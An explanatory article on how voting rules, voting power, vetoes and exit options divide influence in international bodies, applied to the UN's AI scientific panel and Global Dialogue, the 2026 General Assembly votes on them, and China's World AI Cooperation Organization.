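# Bargaining, voting and withdrawal in international AI governance bodies

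## How votes, vetoes and the option to leave divide influence

International AI governance bodies are organisations, treaty conferences and standing meetings through which states try to decide together how to handle AI. They include a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue under the United Nations, the World AI Cooperation Organization (originally a Chinese initiative), and the parties to the Council of Europe's convention on AI. None of them yet controls frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Stronger bodies have only been proposed, and the states that might join one would have to agree on who sits in it, how it counts votes, who can block a decision, and what happens when a member objects or leaves.

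A joint governance body is a permanent arrangement through which several states make decisions that apply to all of them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four that states could set up for AI: a commission to build scientific agreement about risks, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, a partnership to give underserved countries access to advanced systems, and a joint research project on safety. They saw getting states to take part as one of the main problems for the standard-setting organisation. More speculatively, they suggested that sharing access to frontier systems could persuade states to join, though the risk of misuse limits how widely anyone could share them.

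States can therefore bargain over access to technology as well as seats, votes, the agenda and the budget, and they can often trade one of these for another. A state with few votes can still do well if it chairs the committee that sets the agenda, and a state that pays most of the budget can threaten to stop paying. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, a single number called the quota determines what a member pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes, as Petróczy (2025) explains in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, also ties votes to contributions. The European Union has about 45 percent of the votes and no other member has much more than 10 percent, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their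 voting structures* (2026).

### The voting rules

Under unanimity, a proposal fails if any member votes against it. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, decides tax questions this way. Consensus is similar but requires no vote, because the chair treats a decision as adopted if no member formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally works by consensus, although its rules also allow votes, with a two-thirds majority needed to admit a member and three quarters to waive an obligation. A state that dislikes a proposal but does not want to be seen opposing it can stay silent under consensus, whereas a formal vote would put its position on record.

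Majority voting requires more than half the votes. The UN General Assembly decides ordinary questions by a majority of the members present and voting, with one vote for each state. A supermajority is any higher threshold short of unanimity, such as the two thirds needed to amend the World Health Organization's constitution. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes and can be combined with any threshold. The IMF uses weighted votes and requires a simple majority for most business and 70 or 85 percent for listed decisions.

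Some vetoes are written into the rules, while others result from the size of a member's voting share. In the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. The IMF's rules don't mention an American veto, but the United States holds 16.49 percent of the votes and can therefore block any decision that requires 85 percent. It can also block amendments at the World Bank's main lending arm, which require 85 percent too. The World Bank's *United States* page gives the American share there as 16.05 percent on 1 April 2026. Where no single member has enough votes to block a decision, several can do so together.

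The literature usually explains states' choice of voting rule as a trade-off. A high threshold makes decisions slow, and a low one exposes each member to decisions that hurt it. States readily join a body that requires unanimity, since nobody can outvote them, but then find it hard to get anything done. Majority rule speeds up decisions but makes states that expect to lose reluctant to join. Weighted votes reassure powerful states but disadvantage the rest. Forethought's survey reproduces a count of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded after the Second World War, of which around 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes. Forethought calls the survey a rough note, and it relies partly on conversations with language models. The count also leaves out a lot of detail, because most organisations use several rules for different decisions. The strictest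 rules tend to cover money, security and changes to the rules themselves.

### Why weight is not power

A member's voting weight is its share of the votes. Its voting power is how often its vote decides the outcome, and the two can differ greatly. The most common measure of power is the Banzhaf index, which the American jurist John Banzhaf published in 1965. The index is based on every combination of members whose votes would pass a proposal. A member's vote is critical in a combination if the member could defeat the proposal by changing sides. A member's index is its number of critical votes divided by the total for all members.

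Take a body with three members: A with 50 votes, B with 30 and C with 20.

| Members in favour | Votes | Threshold of 51 | Threshold of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | Passes; A and B critical | Passes; A and B critical |
| A and C | 70 | Passes; A and C critical | Fails |
| B and C | 50 | Fails | Fails |
| A, B and C | 100 | Passes; only A critical | Passes; A and B critical |

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20, so no member can pass anything alone. A member is critical when a winning coalition would lose without it, and its power is its share of all the critical positions. At a threshold of 51, A is critical three times and B and C once each, so their power is 60, 20 and 20 percent. B has no more power than C despite its ten extra votes. At 75, A and B are critical twice each and C never, so the division becomes 50, 50 and 0. C still has a fifth of the votes but can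 no longer affect any outcome. The higher threshold gives B a veto but does not help A, which could already block everything at 51 because B and C together have only 50 votes.

At the lower threshold, C's remedy is a binding agreement with B to vote together. They then act as one voter with 50 votes facing another with 50. Since each side needs the other, B and C together hold half the power, up from the 40 percent they held in total when voting separately.

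From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg, a founding member of the European Economic Community, had a vote in the Community's Council that could never decide whether a measure passed (Felsenthal and Machover 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a measure needed twelve to pass. Every other member had an even number of votes, so the others could never total exactly eleven, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Belgium, by comparison, was decisive in 6 of the 32 ways in which the other five members could vote.

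They also warn against the common mistake of using the index to compare voting rules. Because the shares always add up to 100 percent, they allow comparison of members under one rule but can mislead when the rule changes. Suppose three members have one vote each. Each has a third of the power under both majority rule and unanimity. But if the others vote at random, the chance that a given member's vote decides the matter is one half under majority rule and one quarter under unanimity. This probability is the older measure, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. In the example with 50, 30 and 20 votes, increasing the threshold lowers A's probability from three quarters to one half, raises B's from one quarter to one half and reduces C's to zero.

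In a large body such as the IMF, a member's power depends heavily on the voting threshold. Petróczy calculates that the United States, with 16.49 percent of the votes, has 23.26 percent of the power when a simple majority suffices and 2.91 percent when the IMF requires 85 percent. At the 85 percent threshold, Japan, China and Germany each have the same 2.91 percent of the power, with about a third as many votes as the United States. The gap between voting weights and power would be smallest at a threshold of 58 or 60 percent, depending on the measure used. Petróczy also cites a study of an earlier IMF reform that would have reduced the voting weights of 38 countries but increased their power.

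The figure of 2.91 percent seems low for a state with a veto because the index merges two abilities. The sociologist James Coleman separated them in 1971. The power to prevent action is how often a member could defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass, and the power to initiate action is how often it could rescue one that would otherwise fail. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (2002) calculated both from 1999 vote shares, when the United States held 17.55 percent of the votes and Japan held 6.30 percent.

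| Majority required | Share of possible votes that pass a proposal | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 85% | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

As the threshold rises, the United States can block decisions slightly more easily but has almost no power to get them passed, while Japan comes close to having its own veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, made a similar argument in 1943. When the Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions, which would give them a veto, he replied that small groups could then block the United States too. Gold-producing countries, for instance, might stop it from changing the gold value of the dollar. The Americans got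 the four-fifths rule, and in 1969 the members raised the threshold from 80 to 85 percent so that the United States could keep its veto while paying in a smaller share.

Leech concludes that the United States would have more influence if the IMF took every decision by simple majority. That follows only if the United States values passing its own proposals as much as blocking those of others, and a state content with existing rules may prefer the veto. The figures in the bottom row also need care because they assume that each country votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. If 178 countries voted that way, they would almost never produce an 85 percent majority. In practice, governments talk beforehand, share interests and withdraw proposals that would fail. The IMF does take decisions at 85 percent, including the quota increase that its members agreed in December 2023.

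Some political scientists have rejected power indices altogether, arguing that a measure that leaves out what governments want cannot explain what they do. Leech answers that the indices are meant for designing institutions. Felsenthal and Machover make a similar distinction. They compare equal formal power to equality before the law, which leaves people unequal in most other ways, and add that diplomatic skill, pressure and strength of feeling also affect influence. Using the indices for design seems right for a body that does not yet exist, since nobody knows which questions will come before it or who will side with whom. Forecasting a particular vote, however, requires information about preferences.

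Formal votes are rare at the IMF. Its Executive Board, which runs daily business, avoids them and seeks consensus. Leech thinks the voting shares still shape the bargaining, because everyone involved knows who would win a vote.

### The outside option

Votes count among states that have joined and intend to stay. Before a state joins, and again whenever it thinks of leaving, its influence depends on its outside option: what it can get without the body. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for how two parties would divide a gain in that situation. In the symmetric version, each receives the value of its outside option plus half the surplus, where the surplus is what cooperation adds to the two outside options combined:

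share = own outside option + ½ × (total − both outside options)

Suppose two states have 100 to divide, and their outside options, what each would get without a deal, are worth 40 and 10. The surplus from a deal is 50, and if they share it equally, they end up with 65 and 35. If the weaker state finds an alternative worth 20, the surplus shrinks to 40 and the split becomes 60 and 40. The weaker state gains 5 without leaving or voting. The stronger state can also gain 5 by reducing the weaker state's alternative from 10 to nothing, which makes the split 70 and 30.

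Nash derived the rule from four conditions: no other available agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off; parties in identical positions get identical shares; the units used to measure each party's gains do not affect the result; and removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome. Critics have mostly disputed the fourth. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later replaced it with a different condition and obtained another rule, which gives the same answer in the example above but can give a different one when one party's loss does not become the other's gain at a constant rate. The calculation also assumes two parties who know each other's alternatives, a gain they can divide like money, and a binding agreement. A body for AI would have many members who could form coalitions, and protection from a dangerous system is hard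 to divide. The example shows the direction in which outside options shift the outcome, but it cannot predict what each member would get.

Nash's rule also does not describe how the parties reach agreement. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers and each loses something with every delay, so the more patient one gets more. If both are equally patient and offers follow quickly, they split 100 roughly in half. Suppose one of them could instead leave for good and collect 40. It would still stay, because staying brings it about 50, so the other has no reason to offer it more. The option to leave therefore does not increase its share, though an alternative worth 40 raised a state's share to 65 under Nash's rule. Nash's figures fit a state that keeps benefiting from its alternative while talks are deadlocked, for instance by running its own AI programme,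 while Rubinstein's fit one that must abandon the talks to get it.

A threat to leave is credible if, when the time came to act, the state would be better off leaving than accepting the terms on offer. Lost access, money already spent, a long notice period and the lack of a substitute all make leaving less attractive. A state can strengthen its threat beforehand by building its own system or finding other partners. Even a credible threat wins concessions only if other members would also lose from the departure, so they may believe a small state's threat and still ignore it. The United States had much more leverage when it negotiated Intelsat, the satellite consortium that weighted votes by investment, because it could have built a system alone and everyone else wanted it to join.

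Some states use the outside option by never joining. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, divides its council into groups of states with different interests, and a substantive decision requires a majority in each group. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because it did not get weighted votes. That explanation is probably too simple, since the American government signed a revised agreement in 1994 but the Senate has not approved it.

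### Exit and voice

The usual names for a dissatisfied member's two responses, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change things from inside. In an international body, voice covers votes against, abstentions, boycotts, walkouts and refusals to sign. Voting power is one source of voice, and a veto is about the most voice a rule can give a member.

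The possibility of exit can make others listen, as the bargaining examples suggest, but Hirschman argued that easy exit can also weaken voice, the pressure for change from within. One of his starting cases was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers most able to press for improvement had taken their freight elsewhere. A governance body could likewise fail to improve if the members who care most about reforming it are those with the best alternatives. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is whatever keeps a member complaining for longer before it leaves.

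A state that leaves an AI safety body escapes its rules and fees but remains exposed to systems that others build. Ho and colleagues make the related point that national regulation may not protect a country from AI developed elsewhere. States without frontier developers should therefore find it more attractive to influence the body from within, since leaving gains them little safety. A state that has such developers may gain more freedom to build by leaving.

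Members can also force one another out. At the IMF, suspending a member's voting rights requires a 70 percent majority and compulsory withdrawal requires 85 percent, according to the fund's 2016 list of special majorities. The United States is therefore the only state that can block any expulsion alone, including its own.

### Representative membership and representative decisions

A body's membership is representative if the states its decisions affect, or a fair cross-section of them, hold seats, which is easy to check by counting. Its decisions are representative if those states also have a corresponding influence on them, which depends on votes, vetoes, the agenda and who speaks for whom.

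The IMF has 191 members but divides votes among them very unequally. Its founders gave every member 250 basic votes regardless of size, as a concession to the legal equality of states, but did not increase these votes as quotas grew. By Leech's figures, their share of all votes fell from over 14 percent in 1956 to 2.1 percent in 1999. A 2008 reform fixed that share at 5.502 percent. Even so, by the IMF's count, the United States had 421,961 votes in 2012 and Tuvalu had 755.

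In 1999 the Executive Board had 24 directors for 178 to 182 countries. Most countries shared a director with others, and a director cannot split the group's votes.

Italy held 3.3 percent of the votes in the IMF, and its director cast 4.27 percent on behalf of a Mediterranean group. Italy, Canada, Brazil, India, Argentina and Switzerland each held more than half the votes of their own group. If those groups settled their positions by majority, their other members were represented but had no power. Leech notes that the IMF's rules do not prescribe how a group decides. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* models the groups as small voting bodies inside the larger one and finds that the system gives disproportionate power to some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands.

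One proposed remedy is a double majority, which requires most of the member states as well as most of the weighted votes. The IMF uses a version of this to amend its founding articles, requiring the agreement of three fifths of the members, who must hold 85 percent of the votes. Poor countries can block an amendment if enough of them act together, but they cannot pass one without the United States.

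In a small body where only the states with frontier AI developers had seats, each member might have a fair say in every decision, but most of the people affected would live in states without a seat.

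## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI: one vote for each state

In the UN General Assembly every state has a seat and one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as that of the United States. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can order a government or a company to do anything. States have since voted on them twice. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members. In November 57 states opposed a Russian text about both bodies.

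An equal vote gives each state little power in a large assembly. By Penrose's measure of voting power, each of the UN's 193 members would cast the deciding vote in about 6 percent of simple-majority votes. A group of 20 states that always voted together would decide about 87 percent. Weaker states therefore do much of their work through blocs. The largest is the Group of 77, which now has more than 130 developing countries and often speaks jointly with China.

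### The case for including everyone

Supporters of a UN role often cite a count by the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts that published its final report in September 2024. The experts looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven states took part in all of them and 118 in none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, and *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) traces much of the political pressure behind the November vote to their exclusion.

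Only members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, could have taken part in all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. This makes the figure of seven less striking. The figure of 118 absent states doesn't have this problem, but it measures only membership. Most of the initiatives produced principles or declarations without legal force, so the absent states mainly lost a chance to influence wording that later rules might copy.

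Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders with data and models, and that no country escapes the effects. The report, which they led for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, recommends a system centred on the UN. Their argument supports common rules of some kind, but it does not show that one vote for each state is the best way to write them.

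Governments' interest in AI has grown. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual general debate, up from five in 2022, according to figures from the Assembly's president reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

### What the resolution created

The advisory body had proposed seven measures, including a global fund for AI, an exchange for technical standards and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, set up only the scientific panel and the Dialogue. It excludes military uses of AI from the work of both (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian).

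The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not formally represent their governments. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates, applies published criteria and sends the Assembly a list of 40 people to appoint. He must consider expertise, regional balance and gender balance, and include people from countries at different levels of technological development. He must also give due regard to candidates that governments nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

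The limit on nationality requires the panel to draw on at least 20 countries if each member has one nationality. It also allows the United States and China at most two seats each, or 5 percent of the total, however much frontier AI their companies build. A voting system weighted by technical capacity would produce a very different division.

The panel publishes an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs brief the Assembly once or twice a year. The resolution contains no rule for settling disagreements among the 40 experts, which matters because a panel that needs everyone's agreement will tend to publish weaker conclusions than one that can record a dissent.

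The Dialogue takes place each year for one or two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. Governments attend with companies, researchers and other interested groups. They may discuss safe AI systems, the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries, social and economic effects, human rights, human oversight, open-source software, and how to make different national approaches compatible. The president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main themes and write a summary afterwards. The resolution gives the participants no power to adopt rules and does not provide for votes.

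The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, has a somewhat larger task than the first because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes this clause as the most significant change from the previous draft. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. At that review, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, states may also widen the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. A government that wants to influence how the two bodies develop therefore has most reason to attend the 2027 meeting.

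The resolution provides little money for the panel or the Dialogue. The Secretary-General has to support both from existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily to the travel costs of participants from developing countries.

The Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown considerable flexibility but had kept its main demands for help in building capacity and a meaningful part in AI processes. Denmark, for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant. The United States did not call for a vote on the AI text, though it was willing to oppose a resolution alone. At the same meeting, it demanded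 a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

### The vote on the panel's members

Six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the panel. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 members cast no vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

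Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said her government would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with like-minded countries instead. She also complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent.

The panel cannot prescribe policy and the Dialogue cannot adopt rules, so supporting them would not have required the United States to give up any authority. The US objection makes more sense as a concern about the future, because the Assembly, where the United States has one vote among 193, can widen both mandates at the coming review. It is unclear whether objecting early helps. By opposing the panel from the start, the United States put its position on record but gave up some of the influence it would have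 had over the panel as a supporter.

The complaint about selection has some force, because governments could approve or oppose the list but could not choose between candidates. More than 2,600 people applied, and the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, all UN bodies, reviewed them. The Assembly then received as many names as there were seats.

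Ukraine supported the panel and had joined a statement by the EU and others welcoming it, but it had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said that this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such interests and update their disclosures, but it does not say which interests should disqualify them. Because the whole list was put to a single vote, Ukraine could not reject one member without also voting against the other 39, so it abstained.

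Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. It repeated the group's demand for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries fair inclusion in shaping AI governance. Mexico also regretted the vote. Neither risked losing it, but a consensus decision would have let the panel start work with the apparent backing of all 193 members. The Assembly's rules allow any member to prevent this by requesting a vote, which gives every state, strong or weak, the same modest leverage.

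The states that supported the appointments wanted different things from the panel. The EU and Britain stressed its independence, and Britain urged the members to agree and publish their own procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted help for countries with less capacity to be a core issue. Iran asked for developing countries to be heard. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, which left the United States nearly isolated. The United States had not withdrawn from UN appointments in general, and at the same meeting the Assembly named an American to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, without a vote.

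### The first Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began work despite the American objection. Its members met in Madrid in April 2026, and the panel announced that it would launch a preliminary report on 1 July. The Assembly held a briefing on the panel's work on 19 June, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

The first full Dialogue opened on 6 July, five days after the date set for the report. UN Transcripts' *Media stakeout* (2026) records that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, was among those who spoke to the press that day. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the session, and under the resolution its formal product is their summary. Governments neither negotiate that summary nor vote on it, so the session left no formal count of who supported what. The clearest evidence of how states view the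 UN's role comes from the votes before and after the session.

### Russia's draft

In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Second Committee, the General Assembly's economic and financial committee, on which every member state sits. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its title described it as supporting the functioning of the panel and the Dialogue, and its 13 paragraphs affirmed a central role for the UN in discussing AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, called for wider access for developing countries, and did not cover military uses.

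The committee approved the draft resolution on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among those in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets give 42. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, in line with the 183 and 184 that voted on two other texts at the same meeting. The lower figure would bring it to 178.

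Abstentions do not count as votes in the Assembly, so the draft passed with 58 percent of the votes cast, although only 41 percent of the UN's members voted for it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, overstated the result when he claimed that most delegations rejected the arguments of the countries trying to delay important decisions. The draft would have failed if 23 of the abstaining states had voted no.

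The opponents gave several reasons:

| State or group | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| EU (Ireland speaking) | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate digital policy process too soon |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
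| Mexico | In favour | States should respect the existing mandates of the panel and Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue |

The European objection probably refers to the review of the Global Digital Compact, where states are due to discuss the future of both bodies. Language adopted in 2026 on the bodies' role could make it harder to argue for a different role in 2027. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. The British objection is partly circular, since any state can deprive a text of consensus by voting against it. However, Britain had stated this standard before the vote. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *By advancing investment, resilience and reform, we can expand opportunity* records that Britain told the committee earlier in the session that the committee's work should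 respect established mandates and command consensus.

Chumakov gives a simpler explanation in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. He says Western countries used pretexts to avoid decisions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. The American complaint does concern the draft's content, and a country whose companies lead in AI has an obvious interest in resisting language against monopolies. Canada's mainly procedural objection fits his account less well. Some governments may also have disliked the sponsors, although none cited this in the reasons above.

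Western states do not usually vote this way on digital questions in the committee. In 2025 only Argentina and the United States opposed the committee's text on information and communications technologies, and only Israel abstained, according to a United Nations voting record. Britain and Ukraine voted in favour. The comparison suggests that most of the 57 objected to the Russian draft rather than to UN discussion of digital technology.

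Mills describes the November result as the UN's deepest recorded split on AI. Earlier resolutions had passed far more easily. Morning Star reports that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored the first Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States led in March 2024. That July, 140 states backed a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

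| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on AI cooperation | Adopted with the backing of 140 states |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian draft, in committee | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions |

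Some of the change has nothing to do with AI. On the day of the Russian draft, the committee voted on 21 of the 25 texts it dealt with, so voting was routine by then. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) notes that the United States opposed several. But the opposition to the Russian draft was unusually large, since a text on trade and another on sand and dust storms each drew only three votes against.

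The committee's approval is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which was due to consider the draft in December 2026, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. The same 193 states vote there, so a reversal would require many of them to switch sides or to vote against the draft after abstaining. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on "important questions", such as the budget, and under that rule 91 of 136 votes would have to be in favour. However, opponents would need a majority to add AI to the list of important questions, and they did not have one in November.

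### What numbers bring to weaker states

Developing countries gained a good deal from having equal votes when the two bodies were designed. They have a guaranteed co-chair in each, the Secretary-General must look for panel members in less technologically advanced countries, and capacity-building is among the Dialogue's subjects. These gains did not depend on their financial contributions, as votes at the IMF mostly do, or on whether they had AI companies. The resolution passed by consensus, without a vote, but everyone in the negotiations knew that developing countries formed a majority of the membership. Leech makes the same point about bargaining at the IMF.

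That majority is less united on AI than on trade. The trade text in November 2026 received 134 votes, so at least 55 states that supported it did not support the Russian AI draft. At least 38 of the states that had approved the panel in February also did not vote for the Russian draft. A group that divides like this loses the main advantage of its size, and the states in the middle then decide the outcome. In this case, they could have defeated the draft but chose not to.

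Zambia's abstention shows a further limit of formal equality. Its government did not object to a larger UN role, but the draft came without secured funding for developing and least developed countries to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue, where the co-chairs are supposed to work out common understandings. Nearly every state keeps a mission in New York, so few will be absent, but a small mission may have nobody who knows much about AI, and without travel funds it cannot bring an expert from home. A state in that position has a seat and a vote but can contribute little to the consultations that produce the text.

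The majority could in principle vote itself the money, because the budget is one of the few areas in which the Assembly's decisions bind all members, and it can set what each of them owes. Getting them to pay is harder. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026), and the Secretary-General warned that the organisation could run out of cash as early as July 2026, the month of the first Dialogue. A member that falls two full years behind loses its vote in the Assembly. That threat can matter a great deal to a small state whose vote is its main source of influence, but it matters less to a rich state with other ways to get what it wants. At the meeting that appointed the panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines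 had paid enough to bring their arrears below the limit.

### What a majority can do without the United States

The effect of American opposition depends on what the majority is trying to do. A panel that reviews existing research needs scientists, published evidence and a modest budget. The United States could not stop the Assembly from appointing the 40 members, who met two months later. If their reports help a health ministry or a regulator in a country without its own AI institute, the panel will have achieved something without American support. It is too early to know how many governments will use the preliminary report.

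The panel has no power to demand test results or access to models, so it would depend much more on American cooperation if it needed information that frontier AI companies do not publish. A government friendly to the panel could encourage its companies to help, while a hostile one could leave them to decide for themselves.

There is a strong objection to setting limits on frontier AI through a majority that doesn't include the United States. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the budget, so a state that votes against one has no legal duty to follow it. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the American representative at the UN Security Council in September 2026 opposed global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called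 for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there. A government with that aim has little reason to accept limits from a body in which it has one vote.

Finland and Norway tried a different approach the same month, with a declaration that 22 countries supported. It called for mandatory testing of frontier systems before release and raised the possibility of an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States, China and Britain did not sign. Mills concludes that such a body would have little practical effect without these three states, which he regards as the leading AI developers. That seems right for inspections, which require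 the host country's consent or some means of compelling it. The declaration may still be useful, because the 22 governments could require tests before companies sell systems in their own markets.

China, a leading AI state, voted with both UN majorities, the 117 and the 79, and has promoted its own organisation while also supporting the UN. China's vote gives the majority access to a large supplier of AI technology and training, which may matter more to a developing country than the wording of a resolution. It also gives the United States a reason to distrust the result. Lovelace's warning about authoritarian influence applies more easily to a majority that includes Russia and China, although US allies had voted with them in February.

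## The World AI Cooperation Organization: an open body led by its founder

While China was voting with the majority at the UN, it was also founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai and is open to any state. By November 2026, 38 states had signed the founding agreement, which gives China no veto and apparently no more votes than Laos or Togo. China still has influence because it proposed the organisation, will host it and has much more AI technology to offer than most other members.

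### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the plan on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It followed China's 2023 declaration, the Global AI Governance Initiative. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the plan as a response to developing countries' calls to close the gap in digital technology and AI. Russia was an early supporter. Vladimir Putin backed the proposal in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026).

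Other governments seem to have had little time for debate at home. Kazakhstan's public comment period on its plan to join ended on 15 July 2026, the day before the signing ceremony (Zakon.kz, *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации*, 2026). That left no time to renegotiate the text in response.

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement establishing the organization on 16 July, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Besides China, they were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to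 Qianlong's *又有多国签署* (2026). On 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so later signatories also had founding status.

The first 37 signatories did not include the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia or any member of the European Union. WAICO therefore includes only one of the three states that Mills regards as the leading AI developers, China.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (full text in Beijing Daily, 2026), making China the first state to ratify (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 18 November 2026). In treaty law, acceptance commits a state in the same way as ratification.

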